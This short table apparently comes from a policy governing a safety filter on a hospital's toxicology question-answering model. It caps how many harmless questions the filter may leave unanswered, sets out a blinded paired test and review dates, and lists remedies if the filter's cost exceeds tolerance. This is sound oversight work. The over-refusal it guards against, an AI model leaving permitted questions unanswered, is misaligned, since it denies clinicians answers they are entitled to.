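| Margin | At most 2% of harmless questions unanswered by the main model, and a loss of less than 2 percentage points in correct answers |
| Test | About 1,545 paired questions if 10% of results change, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing and graders who don't know which system wrote each answer |
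| Review date | 60 days after launch, and after every change to the model or filter |
| If the cost exceeds the tolerance | Publish the result within a week and correct the problem within 30 days without exceeding the risk limit, or withdraw the filter's approval and have hospital and developer decide together whether to suspend toxicology answers |
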